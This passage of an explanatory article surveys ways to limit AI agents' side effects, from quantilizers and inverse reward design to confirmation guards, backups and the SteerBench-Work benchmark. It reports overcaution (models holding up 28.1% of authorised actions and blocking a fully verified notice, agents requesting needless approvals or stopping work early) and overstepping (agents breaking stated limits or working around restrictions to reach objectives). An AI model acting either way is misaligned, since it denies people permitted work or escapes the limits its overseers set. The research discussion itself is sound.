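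The guarantee is weak when a harm is common. If 20 of the 100 plans scratch the floor and those are the 20 fastest, an agent choosing from the best tenth will always scratch it. Small risks also add up over many decisions. And if the agent chooses each step from the best tenth, instead of choosing a whole plan that way, a dangerous sequence of three steps can become up to 1,000 times as likely.

A quantilizer also loses most of what makes a very capable agent valuable. It rarely chooses plans that ordinary people would almost never try, so one based on ordinary players' moves would seldom find AlphaZero's strange bishop move. The method depends on having a safe set of ordinary plans. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but raises the question of where such a trusted heap would come from. Records of human behaviour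 are an obvious source of plans for unloading lorries, but a much less obvious one for work that no human has done.

### Learning what people mind

None of these methods lets the agent find out what people care about, and the most direct way to do that is to ask them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a method by Zhang and others in which the agent first looks for a plan that changes nothing it isn't sure it may change. If there is none, it asks a person which of those things it may change. This keeps the number of questions down, but the agent needs a list of the things it is unsure about.

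*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017, treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. The designer wrote the reward with certain situations in mind, and other rewards would have worked equally well there. The agent should be careful in situations where these alternatives differ.

Suppose the designer tested the first robot in this article only in rooms without vases. The stated reward fits equally well with a designer who doesn't care about vases and one who would deduct 50 points for breaking one. If the robot treats both as equally likely, the short route's expected score is −12, the average of 13 and −37. The detour scores 11 in either case, so the robot takes the detour.

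But if the test rooms did contain vases and the designer's reward left them out, the robot would infer that vases don't matter. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method assumes the reward is correct for the training environment, so it can't fix something the designer overlooked there. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that it doesn't scale to large, complex settings.

Researchers tested a simpler approach, in which an agent already in use learns a separate penalty from feedback. The agent still puts its task first, but the user sets its *slack*, which is how much worse it may do at the task to avoid side effects. The robot with the 13-point route would need a slack of 2 points to save the vase.

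In one simulation, a robot pushed a box across a room with rugs it could dirty. In another, a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. Correcting the agent whenever it did something unacceptable required the least feedback. Approving or rejecting randomly chosen actions also worked well after about 500 answers, as long as the person rejected mild harms as well as severe ones. Demonstrating the task was less reliable, because the agent learned nothing about places the demonstrations didn't cover. When the side effects were avoidable, the agent typically had to be allowed to perform at most 15% worse on its task than normal to avoid them.

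Every kind of feedback worked less well when the agent couldn't detect what mattered. For example, a robot with no information about floor surfaces can't learn that people object to dirty rugs. The experiments also used accurate, simulated feedback, whereas real people get tired and make mistakes.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also proposed changing the agent's surroundings. A person watches the robot's route, then covers the rug or moves the vase into a corner. In the box simulation, five observed routes were enough to find a change that prevented all avoidable side effects without altering the robot's route. In a driving simulation with potholes, ten were enough, although the car could take up to 25% longer or costlier trips. Changing the surroundings works even if the agent can't learn, but the user has to control the space, and a change that suits one robot may get in another's way.

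### Limits, confirmations and backups for current agents

Software owners can limit side effects by changing the agent's environment, for example by keeping test and live databases separate or withholding a password. This is more reliable than stating limits in the request. Stated limits may help, but an agent can lose track of them or override them.

Asking people to confirm irreversible steps gives them a last chance to object, but those steps can be hard to recognise. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that block hard-to-reverse actions, and labels that let a software provider mark a tool as destructive. The labels are only advisory, so a guard that relies on them can miss a dangerous tool that is mislabelled.

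In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) measured how well models decide when to stop for approval. They wrote 106 workplace scenarios, many based on public incidents, and asked models whether a proposed action should go ahead. Across 30 combinations of models and settings, the models held up 28.1% of authorised actions and allowed 1.0% of unsafe ones.

In one scenario, an agent is about to send 12,400 debt notices using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations stopped it. In a matching scenario, the agent is about to send one notice, and official checks have confirmed the debt, the legal authority and the procedure. Still, 24 of the 30 stopped it. Their decisions seem to have depended more on the resemblance to a known scandal than on the evidence.

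The exact rates depend on whose answers count as correct. Scoring against the majority view of three other raters raised unnecessary holds to 41.1% and lowered unsafe approvals to 0.36%. The models also judged descriptions and had no task of their own to finish. This may explain why they look much more cautious than the agents in ScopeBench, which often broke stated limits to reach an objective. If so, a separate model may judge an action better than the agent that would take it.

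If the 28.1% and 1.0% rates applied to 1,000 actions, of which 10 were unsafe, the model would stop nearly all of the unsafe ones and about 278 of the others. A person would then receive roughly 288 requests, only about 10 of them for unsafe actions. After that many false alarms, the person may start approving every request without reading it, including the unsafe ones, which is known as approval fatigue. Serdar and Mertayak mention approval fatigue as a reason Anthropic has a classifier review its coding agent's actions, but they didn't measure it.

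Backups reduce the need for confirmation because they let people undo some steps that would otherwise be permanent. But they have to be out of the agent's reach, and PocketOS's were not. Backups also can't undo a sent email, a leaked password or a false tip to the police.

Training can also make agents less reckless without making them less capable, as it seems to have done with Mythos 5.1. Teaching agents to ask questions has been harder in at least one case. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained versions learned to ask which person a user meant when a contact's name was ambiguous. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that training needs to include examples of vague requests.

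Agents can also stop too soon. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that on long tasks the model sometimes ends its turn before finishing, for example by listing the remaining work or giving up at an ordinary timeout. This happens more often at the low and medium effort settings. The guide also covers agents that ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. The problem is common enough to need advice, but the guide gives no rates, so it doesn't show how much work people lose.

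Anthropic suggests telling the model to be persistent so that it doesn't stop early. But in its October report, Anthropic also described the behaviour of models that worked around restrictions as persistence. *Feedback That Backfires* warns of the same conflict in small agents. Software that stops them from repeating a failed action makes them try new ones, and an agent that keeps trying may do more damage than one that gets stuck. The paper therefore recommends keeping a limit on the number of steps and requiring confirmation for actions with side effects, even when the agent gets better at finishing its work.
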